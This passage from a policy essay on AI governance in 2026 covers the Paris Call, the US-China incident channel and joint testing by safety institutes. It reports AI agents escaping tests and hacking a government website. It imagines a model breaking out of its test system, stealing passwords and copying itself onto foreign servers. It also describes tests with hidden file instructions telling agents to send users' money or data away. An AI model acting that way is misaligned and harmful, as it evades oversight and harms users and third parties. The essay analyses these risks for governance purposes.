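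The day after the Call, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The Call probably helped draw attention to the subject that week, but the Hugging Face hack and a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI also did.

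### Company accords in Washington and Scotland

A week later, AI executives signed an accord after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) linked the accord to public pressure for regulation and to reports of AI systems escaping their confines. OpenAI had disclosed the week before that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing.

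The two quoted phrases in that headline describe a weak commitment. A moral obligation carries no legal penalty, and companies that police themselves decide whether they have broken their own rules. The president gave up nothing by hosting the signing. He could later penalize a company that ignored the accord, for example by denying it federal contracts, but that would be a separate decision.

In 2023 President Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from leading companies. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was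 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The study may understate compliance here, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, but that secrecy also leaves outsiders with little assurance that the promise is being kept.

Companies have also made pledges to people with much less power than a president. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed in early December 2026 to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text.

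The British king does not run the government, so he cannot fine a company, regulate it or offer it a contract on his own authority. If he and a foundation could bring these companies together and get them to sign, then collecting general pledges requires prestige and an invitation that executives want to accept, rather than the powers of a head of government.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

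French President Emmanuel Macron hosted discussions on the autumn's most detailed agreement at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About fifty people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, The Next Web).

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The newest official list is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry issued on 10 November. It names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine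 companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

Only five of the nine countries on the Paris list had also signed the Call for Control in September. The other fifteen of the Call's twenty signatories, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the Paris list, even though the Paris text cites the Call with approval. They may not have been invited, or may sign later. Still, a government that had asked others for common standards and incident reports in September could easily have endorsed both in November.

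The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta and China had not signed either. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, which overstated the result if "everyone" included Bessent. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the call and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

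Some of the duties in the text are fairly firm. The companies that build frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to install mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase matters because the Hugging Face hack happened during a test, not in a product on sale. Governments commit to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

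Other passages are so qualified that a signatory could hardly break them. Companies will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that does not let outsiders test its models could call that its existing practice. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who pays for large-scale damage. Companies "acknowledge the risk" that someone will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The text gives the Network a possible role in making test results comparable, but no new money or instructions.

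The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that the competent national authorities have set or recognised. The promise adds nothing in a country whose authorities have set no such standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, but the most important national authorities for them are American, and the American government did not sign.

The official Dutch and Élysée versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" in a list of urgent priorities, but the official Canadian version does not. The difference has little practical importance because the word appears in the introduction and creates no duty. Still, a government that wanted to hold another to the text would first have to establish which version they had signed.

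CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the agreement lacked teeth. Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. In September CeSIA had joined two other groups in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The Paris signatories set no such limit. AI Safety Connect nevertheless endorsed the Paris Call, so groups that had wanted much the same thing in September disagreed about whether the text was worth supporting.

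Macron would presumably answer that he secured commitments on independent evaluation, warnings about serious incidents and the responsibility of developers. A defender could add that a company which says publicly that it can shut down a model during training has told employees, journalists and courts what to look for. CeSIA is still right about enforcement, because the text has no penalties, no inspectors and no deadline for companies to have a working shutdown mechanism. Less than a month after the meeting, it is too early to say who has complied, and without deadlines compliance may be hard to judge for a long time.

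### What summit compliance scores measure

No official body tracks whether governments keep the promises they make at AI summits, but the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded promises made at G7 summits for decades. It selects a sample of the commitments that leaders make at each summit, usually the ones it considers most important. Its analysts, many of them students, then search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none.

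The group averages the scores and converts them to a percentage. Suppose five of the eight members (the EU counts as one) comply fully, two comply partly and one does nothing. The total is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, and the average is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. On a scale from −1 to +1, this is three quarters of the way up, so the published figure would be 75%. The average over the G7's history has been about the same, which sounds much better than summit declarations' usual reputation.

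The figure needs careful reading because a government earns points for action that matches its commitment, even if the action doesn't solve the problem or was already planned before the summit. Vague promises are also easier to keep. A government that opened a confidential inbox for whistleblowers could score full marks on that part of the Paris Call, while a government that signed an ambitious treaty and carried out half of it would score lower. Leaders therefore get higher compliance scores if they are as cautious in their promises as Snyder and Borghard found them to be in their threats.

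The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a stricter method. They compared the economic promises of the summits from 1975 to 1989 with what later happened to growth, inflation, trade and other targets, and put compliance at about a third. Their method has the opposite fault, because a government can do everything it promised and still miss a growth target for reasons outside its control. The true compliance rate probably lies between the two figures, and neither study shows what governments would have done without a summit.

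John Kirton, who founded the G7 Research Group, worked with Nikolai Roudev and Laura Sunderland to study health commitments made at the leaders' summits from 1996 to 2006. To improve compliance, they recommended that leaders define their promises better, set a one-year deadline, draw on the World Health Organization and create a regular forum for health ministers. The advice about ministers is sensible, since someone has to follow up on a promise after the summit. But the evidence for it is limited. Governments tend to arrange regular ministerial meetings on subjects they already care about, so their interest, rather than the meetings, could explain higher compliance. A convincing test would compare similar promises with and without ministerial follow-up, but leaders do not choose at random which promises get it.

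The Seoul commitments offer some evidence that the point about deadlines applies to AI. Most of the signatories published a framework, many of them in the weeks before the deadline, the Paris summit. People are still arguing about the promises that had no date.

### Which promises needed a leader

| Promise | Main result | Could ministers or officials have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and the institutes | Created organisations, at a cost to taxpayers | Probably, though perhaps later and in fewer countries |
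| Seoul company commitments | Imposed a cost on companies, which some have since reduced | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement | Neither a visible cost nor an organisation | Probably not |
| Call for Control | Neither | Yes |
| White House accord | Neither, beyond a moral obligation | Probably |
| Paris Call | Some cost to companies, very little to governments | Mostly |

Foreign ministers signed one of these promises, the Call for Control, on behalf of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Nothing in the text suggests that their signatures committed their countries to less than the other signatories' did. A call signed only by foreign ministers would have attracted fewer journalists, but its content could have been the same.

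Much of the cooperation in the Paris Call also exists in agreements that ministers announced. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and work together on technical standards. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) names a minister, Kanishka Narayan, alongside the department. He also appears on the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three days after the Paris meeting, which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. The prime ministers may have approved both agreements in private, but neither needed a summit. The Canadian agreement also gives two named institutes joint work to do, which is more specific than most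 of the Paris text.

A minister might have had more trouble getting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to attend on the same day, because chief executives find it harder to turn down a president. Macron's position probably explains some of the Paris Call's reach among companies, though it did not persuade Google. A few weeks later, Google signed the principles that grew out of the king's meeting in Scotland.

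The creation of the institutes is harder to judge. A science minister can usually set up a small office within an existing budget, and the American institute began inside an agency that already existed. But most ministers can't find £100 million in new money without the finance ministry, and Sunak took a strong personal interest in the subject. Without a prime minister who wanted a summit, Britain might have created a smaller institute or created one later, though neither would have required a declaration from twenty-eight countries.

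## Responding to an AI emergency

Ministers could have obtained most of the promises on AI that heads of government have secured. Heads of government may be harder to replace in an emergency, when a government may have to overrule a company or reassure a rival within hours. But responding also involves detecting the event, judging how serious it is, warning others, ordering someone to act and coordinating with other countries, and the people who understand the problem often lack the legal power to act on it.

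### An imagined incident

Suppose that on a Friday night an American company is testing an unreleased model on software tasks. The model finds a flaw in the test system, reaches the internet, steals passwords and uses them to run copies of itself on rented servers in Germany, Singapore and China. By Saturday afternoon payments are failing at several Chinese banks, and security officials in Beijing suspect an American attack. No known incident has gone this far, but in 2026 AI agents got out of their tests and into other organisations' systems.

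An AI company's engineers are most likely to detect a model's escape, because they have the logs of what it did. Governments see only the effects and may learn the cause late. An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but the public learned of it only in September.

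Reporting rules would not close this gap. California gives large developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In the imagined case, a company could meet the two-day deadline and still report on Sunday night, more than a day after the banks' problems began.

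Someone then has to work out how many copies of the model exist and whether anybody told it to attack banks. The engineers know the model best, staff at the American institute may have tested an earlier version, and intelligence agencies can see parts of foreign networks that the others cannot. The institute works with companies through voluntary agreements, so it can ask for the logs but not demand them. A president cannot help with this diagnosis, but if the experts think an accident is 80% likely and sabotage by an employee 20% likely, choosing between telling Beijing at once and waiting for a better answer is a political decision, because a wrong message could be as damaging as a late one.

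The warning could be short, but it would reveal a company's secrets, perhaps some intelligence, and the fact that an American system had caused the damage. The head of a testing institute would not normally have the authority to send it. A minister might, and a standing agreement could give that authority to a duty officer.

The company can shut down its own computers without an order. The copies on rented servers are harder to shut down because the firms that own those servers answer to other governments. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the EU market, but this model was never on the market. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 before Parliament votes on them. An American president has wide economic powers against threats from abroad, but these are poorly suited to a mistake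 by an American company.

National computer emergency teams could handle much of the coordination abroad. They already exchange technical details of attacks, and could tell the German and Singaporean hosting firms which servers to disconnect. But the teams could not persuade the Chinese leadership that the United States had not attacked China, or stop it from retaliating. A call from the president would probably do more on both counts than sharing logs.

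### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to build a channel for roughly this kind of event. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Officials did much of the work that followed. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. AI therefore reached the presidents through finance and trade officials, and no public statement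 gives a role to either country's AI testing bodies.

Trump did not sound eager for an agreement. On 24 September he wrote that superintelligence, or "SI", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). At the UN, he had just rejected international governance of AI. He could still consistently accept an incident channel, because it would not limit what American companies build.

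The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

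The Chinese and American militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents. Two days after the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry said it still wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI but would also use the dialogue with Washington, according to 吴 and 冯's Xinhua report *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026).

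Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge of them. Each would also be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

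### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the second day of the APEC leaders' meeting. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, although it lists cooperation on narcotics, illegal immigration and online fraud.

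Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. The two positions do differ, but Xi's statement was no more specific than Trump's. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

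By early December, neither the US nor China had announced that the planned November exchange had happened. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not set a separate date for it. A week later, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met in private, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

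### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what either side should do after an alert. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz pointed out that they had not defined an incident, and EconoTimes found all three questions still open in mid-November. It also cited two researchers. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two sides start by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even that.

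A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. Suppose models in the two countries escape their limits 200 times a year, and two of those escapes could seriously harm the other country. A screening rule that catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the other 198 would produce about twelve alerts a year, ten of them false. Two duty offices could easily handle an alert a month, but a president who received mostly false alarms might soon stop taking the calls. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but might miss one of the two dangerous escapes. Real figures won't be available until companies report incidents in a common form.

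People who know what escapes look like should choose the threshold, and the presidents are unlikely to do it themselves. They could order their officials to choose it by a set date, but neither has done so publicly. The Paris Call's promise of early warning is no substitute, because neither government signed it.

Even a well-staffed channel would not prevent the imagined incident. Abiri, writing for Caixin, noted that notification helps only after something has gone wrong. He argued that the obvious next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and that Trump's opposition to regulation is an obstacle there.

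### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This is the fastest known government action against an AI model. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. No summit declaration on AI has affected a company's products so directly.

The case supports the claim that an executive can act quickly without a new law or an international agreement. It is weaker support for the claim that only a head of government can do so, because a department issued the order under powers that Congress had already granted. A president's support makes such an order easier to issue and harder for a company to resist, but a minister or agency with the right legal powers could also issue one.

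Acting quickly also had a drawback. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system. An executive order of June 2026 had called only for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government early access to their top models, and had explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The government can still force a company to withdraw a model, even though the company formally needs no licence to release one.

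Secrecy makes the decision hard to assess. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The models' return could mean that Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or that the government had overreacted. If officials had published a threshold, they could have shown which it was.

Export controls would also be a poor tool in the imagined incident. The Commerce Department can stop a company from offering a model to foreign customers, but it cannot recall copies already running on servers in Singapore.

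### Lines between leaders

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced both superpowers that their leaders needed a faster way to communicate. The Soviet leader Khrushchev's long message of 26 October, which offered a way to end the crisis, took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. American and Soviet negotiators met in Geneva and signed an agreement on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and the Moscow–Washington hotline opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than a telephone, which gave each side time to translate and think. Military operators tested it every hour to make sure it would work on the rare occasions when leaders needed it.

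On 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. The two exchanged about twenty messages before the war ended. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the planes but could not tell what they were for. A technical body could have reported the planes' position, but the president could say with more authority what he intended to do with them.

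Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance, and it cannot make either leader want peace. But each government knew the messages came from the other's leader and could answer them within hours.

American and Chinese forces have had less success. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but the Chinese side refused. It had cancelled several military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

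The crisis line between the American and Chinese militaries closed and reopened because of political decisions at the highest level, not equipment faults. Chinese officials have often withheld military contact when relations are bad, and some Chinese analysts worry that a dependable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the two countries' top generals spoke five weeks later.

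An AI channel could fail in the same way. If Beijing suspends it over Taiwan, or Washington over stolen technology, good thresholds and a trained staff will not help. The two presidents can reduce this risk by agreeing publicly to keep the channel open during other disputes. They have not done so, and the record from 2022 and 2023 gives some reason to doubt that such a promise would be kept.

### Warning neighbours about a nuclear accident

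The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet leadership knew of the accident that day and had the authority to warn other countries, but chose not to. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity that had not come from their own reactors, and Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government made a brief announcement that evening.

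After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo in early May, called for a convention that would oblige governments to report nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made a similar proposal later that month. Government experts drafted the text in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion, and came into force on 27 October. Few treaties have moved so quickly. The accident created the political will, and specialists had already done much of the drafting in voluntary guidelines on the same subject, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had published in 1985.

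The convention settles in advance most of the questions that the American and Chinese governments have left open, so no president has to approve the format of a message during an accident. A country must report an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material if the material could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident "forthwith", and follow up with details such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Every member names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA passes reports on.

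The treaty still depends on a government's willingness to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. In 2019, Olivier Masson and many other scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but the Russian government denied that an accident had happened there. Outsiders might have no comparable evidence if an AI model escaped inside a company's network, so a notification agreement for AI would rely even more on honest reporting.

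### Central banks in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is the best precedent for giving technocrats a central role in an emergency, as Bremmer and Suleyman proposed for AI. European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars and could no longer renew the loans. Their central banks could create euros or pounds, but not dollars.

The US Federal Reserve gave the European Central Bank dollars in exchange for euros of equal value, under an arrangement called a swap line. The two banks agreed to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a fixed date, with interest. The European Central Bank then lent the dollars to banks in Europe and accepted the risk that those banks would not repay.

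The Federal Reserve's first swap lines, announced on 12 December 2007, offered up to $20 billion to the European Central Bank and $4 billion to the Swiss National Bank. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve enlarged the lines repeatedly, raising the total to $620 billion on 29 September. That day the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan that President George W. Bush and congressional leaders had supported. Congress passed a revised plan four days later. In mid-October the Federal Reserve removed the limits on its lines with the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. It eventually had lines with fourteen central banks, and the amount outstanding passed $580 billion in December.

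G20 leaders held their first summit on 14 and 15 November 2008, weeks after central bankers had made the largest decisions on swap lines. The central bankers moved faster than an elected president who needed votes in Congress, so heads of government are not always the only ones who can act at great scale in an emergency. The other central banks repaid the Federal Reserve in full, and the swap lines closed in February 2010.

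They could do this because Congress had long before given the Federal Reserve the legal authority, and it could create the money itself. The officials also knew one another, had used emergency swaps after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and agreed on a measure of the danger, which was the price banks were paying to borrow dollars. Politics still played some part, as Federal Reserve officials consulted the Treasury and the State Department before extending $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore.

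AI institutes have almost none of this. They lack comparable legal powers, their tests do not yet produce one measure of danger that every government accepts, and few of them have handled an international crisis together. An order to shut down a model could also cost one company billions and help its rivals, whereas a swap line helped banks on both sides of the Atlantic and earned the Federal Reserve interest. Elected politicians have a better claim than officials to make that choice. If they want officials to make it, they need to say so in law beforehand and require the officials to explain their decisions afterwards.

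### What has to be ready before anyone calls the president

| Task | What specialists have to prepare | When it takes a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | Monitoring inside companies and rules for reporting within hours | Before the event, to help get the rules into law |
| Judging it | Common levels of severity and access to the company's logs | When the government must choose before the facts are clear |
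| Warning others | Named contacts, a standard message and a line that staff test regularly | When the other side doubts that the event was an accident |
| Ordering action | Legal powers that fit AI, and officials trained to use them | When ministries disagree or the order would do great economic harm |
| Coordinating abroad | Working ties between technical teams | When another government refuses to help or may retaliate |

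A leader is hardest to replace when another government fears an attack. Johnson could explain what his aircraft were doing because he commanded them, and no institute director could give Beijing a similar assurance about American intentions. Leaders also have to make decisions that the law authorises nobody else to make, but they can delegate some of these in advance. For example, a government can authorise a duty officer to send a standard warning and an agency to cut off an escaped model for 48 hours, which leaves the president time to deal with the foreign government.

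A nervous official with delegated powers could shut down a harmless system or send a message that causes a panic, so the powers should be narrow and expire quickly unless a minister renews them. Governments would also need rules for when an incident is serious enough to convene the leaders themselves. But without some delegation, the imagined warning would have to pass from the company to an agency, then to a minister and then to the president, while Chinese banks were failing.

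The United States and China have so far worked in the opposite order from the central bankers. Their presidents have endorsed a channel, but its staff, thresholds and procedures remain unknown. The nuclear convention shows that experts can supply such details within weeks once leaders want them, though its drafters had existing guidelines to work from and a disaster had made the work urgent.

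## What the technical bodies have produced

The American and Chinese incident channel needs agreed levels of severity, and the people best able to propose them work in technical bodies. Supporters of these bodies expect them to produce steadier and more useful work than leaders' summits do. The record since 2024 supports the claim of steadiness more strongly than that of usefulness. Institute staff have published tests, tools and guidance almost continuously, but most of their joint work covers how to run a test, and very little covers what a government should do about a bad result.

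### Why experts might cooperate when politicians cannot

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany proposed that governments hand particular jobs, such as running railways or controlling epidemics, to international bodies designed for each job, instead of seeking a constitution for the whole world. This approach is called functionalism. People who benefit from one such body have a reason to protect it and to set up others, so cooperation can spread before governments settle their larger disputes. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, has kept letters moving between countries that disagreed about most other things.

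The main objection is that governments give up control of work only while little is at stake. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1966 that European governments would pool their economic policies much more readily than matters of security and prestige. AI testing includes both routine and sensitive work. Few ministers care how an institute scores a model's arithmetic, but testing whether the model can break into a power station produces information that intelligence services may want to keep to themselves.

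Another political scientist, Peter Haas, thought that much of the cooperation between countries came from shared beliefs among experts. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who agree on what causes a problem, how to check claims about it and what kind of policy would help. Ministers turn to these experts when they face a complicated problem. If experts in several countries give the same advice, and some of them take jobs in government, those countries' policies grow more alike. Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where Algeria and Egypt began to support pollution control after marine scientists gained influence in their governments.

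Haas's mechanism depends on the experts agreeing. AI researchers share many views on how to measure a model, but they disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and how soon. Ministers can also pick advisers who already share their opinions, which makes it hard to show that the experts changed anything.

In *A New World Order* (2004), the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter described governments as collections of regulators, judges and legislators who deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to trust, and they copy one another's methods. They often need no treaty because they can carry out their agreements using powers they already have at home. One of her examples was the Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors agreed in 1988 on how much capital international banks must hold.

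Pierre-Hugues Verdier, also a lawyer, replied in 2009 that such networks do badly when countries disagree about who should bear the costs, or have good reasons to cheat. Even the Basel agreement needed some pressure, which came when the United States and Britain first reached their own deal in January 1987 and other countries faced the prospect of rules written without them. AI institutes are in a weaker position than bank supervisors because most have no legal powers at home.

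The institutes have generally cooperated easily on measurement and had difficulty when results involved security or money, as these writers and their critics would expect.

### Three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, just before the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and met weekly to compare notes. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school mathematics problems, the Singaporean team first recorded 89.9% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answers and in the limits they had set on how long the model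 could reason. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

A reading test produced a wider gap. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7, mainly because each team had given it different instructions and the Americans had spent more time improving theirs. None of these scores is simply wrong, but if governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have required them to act.

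*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second exercise, held in early 2025. Nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not listed as a participant, though it stayed in the Network. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested whether the models would help with crimes, invade someone's privacy or infringe intellectual property, and whether users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards.

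On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English. Because human marking is slow, a third AI model also marked the answers. Its marks differed from the humans' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Typically, in these cases, the tested model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the marking model rated the answer acceptable.

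Canadian reviewers ran into a problem with a prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Better measurement cannot solve this problem, since the same answer could be unacceptable in one country and legal in another.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The same nine members took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Singaporean institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's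 money or data to a stranger. A large closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open one passed 14% to 35%.

These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in the execution. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46% by about eight points in either direction. The two AI models that marked the agents' work disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and they wrongly classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

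The UK AI Security Institute led a second set of tests, on hacking. Staff from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models through public collections of security puzzles, according to the institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The models solved almost no extra puzzles when testers doubled the amount of text they could produce in each attempt, from 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5 million. The participants cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models. In 2026 the institute reported that raising such limits does change how capable newer agents appear, so a testing rule in this field can go out of date within a year.

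As functionalists would hope, teams from different countries used the exercises to compare their methods and correct some of the differences, without first having to resolve a political dispute. But the models the members named were not the most capable of their time, and in each exercise the participants said the test results were not their main concern.

### What the 2026 guidance settles

The Network first turned these lessons into guidance in February 2026, when its members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The agreed points are sensible and uncontroversial. For example, evaluators should have a clear objective and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. In July the members completed a longer document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced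 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), for outside organisations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments.

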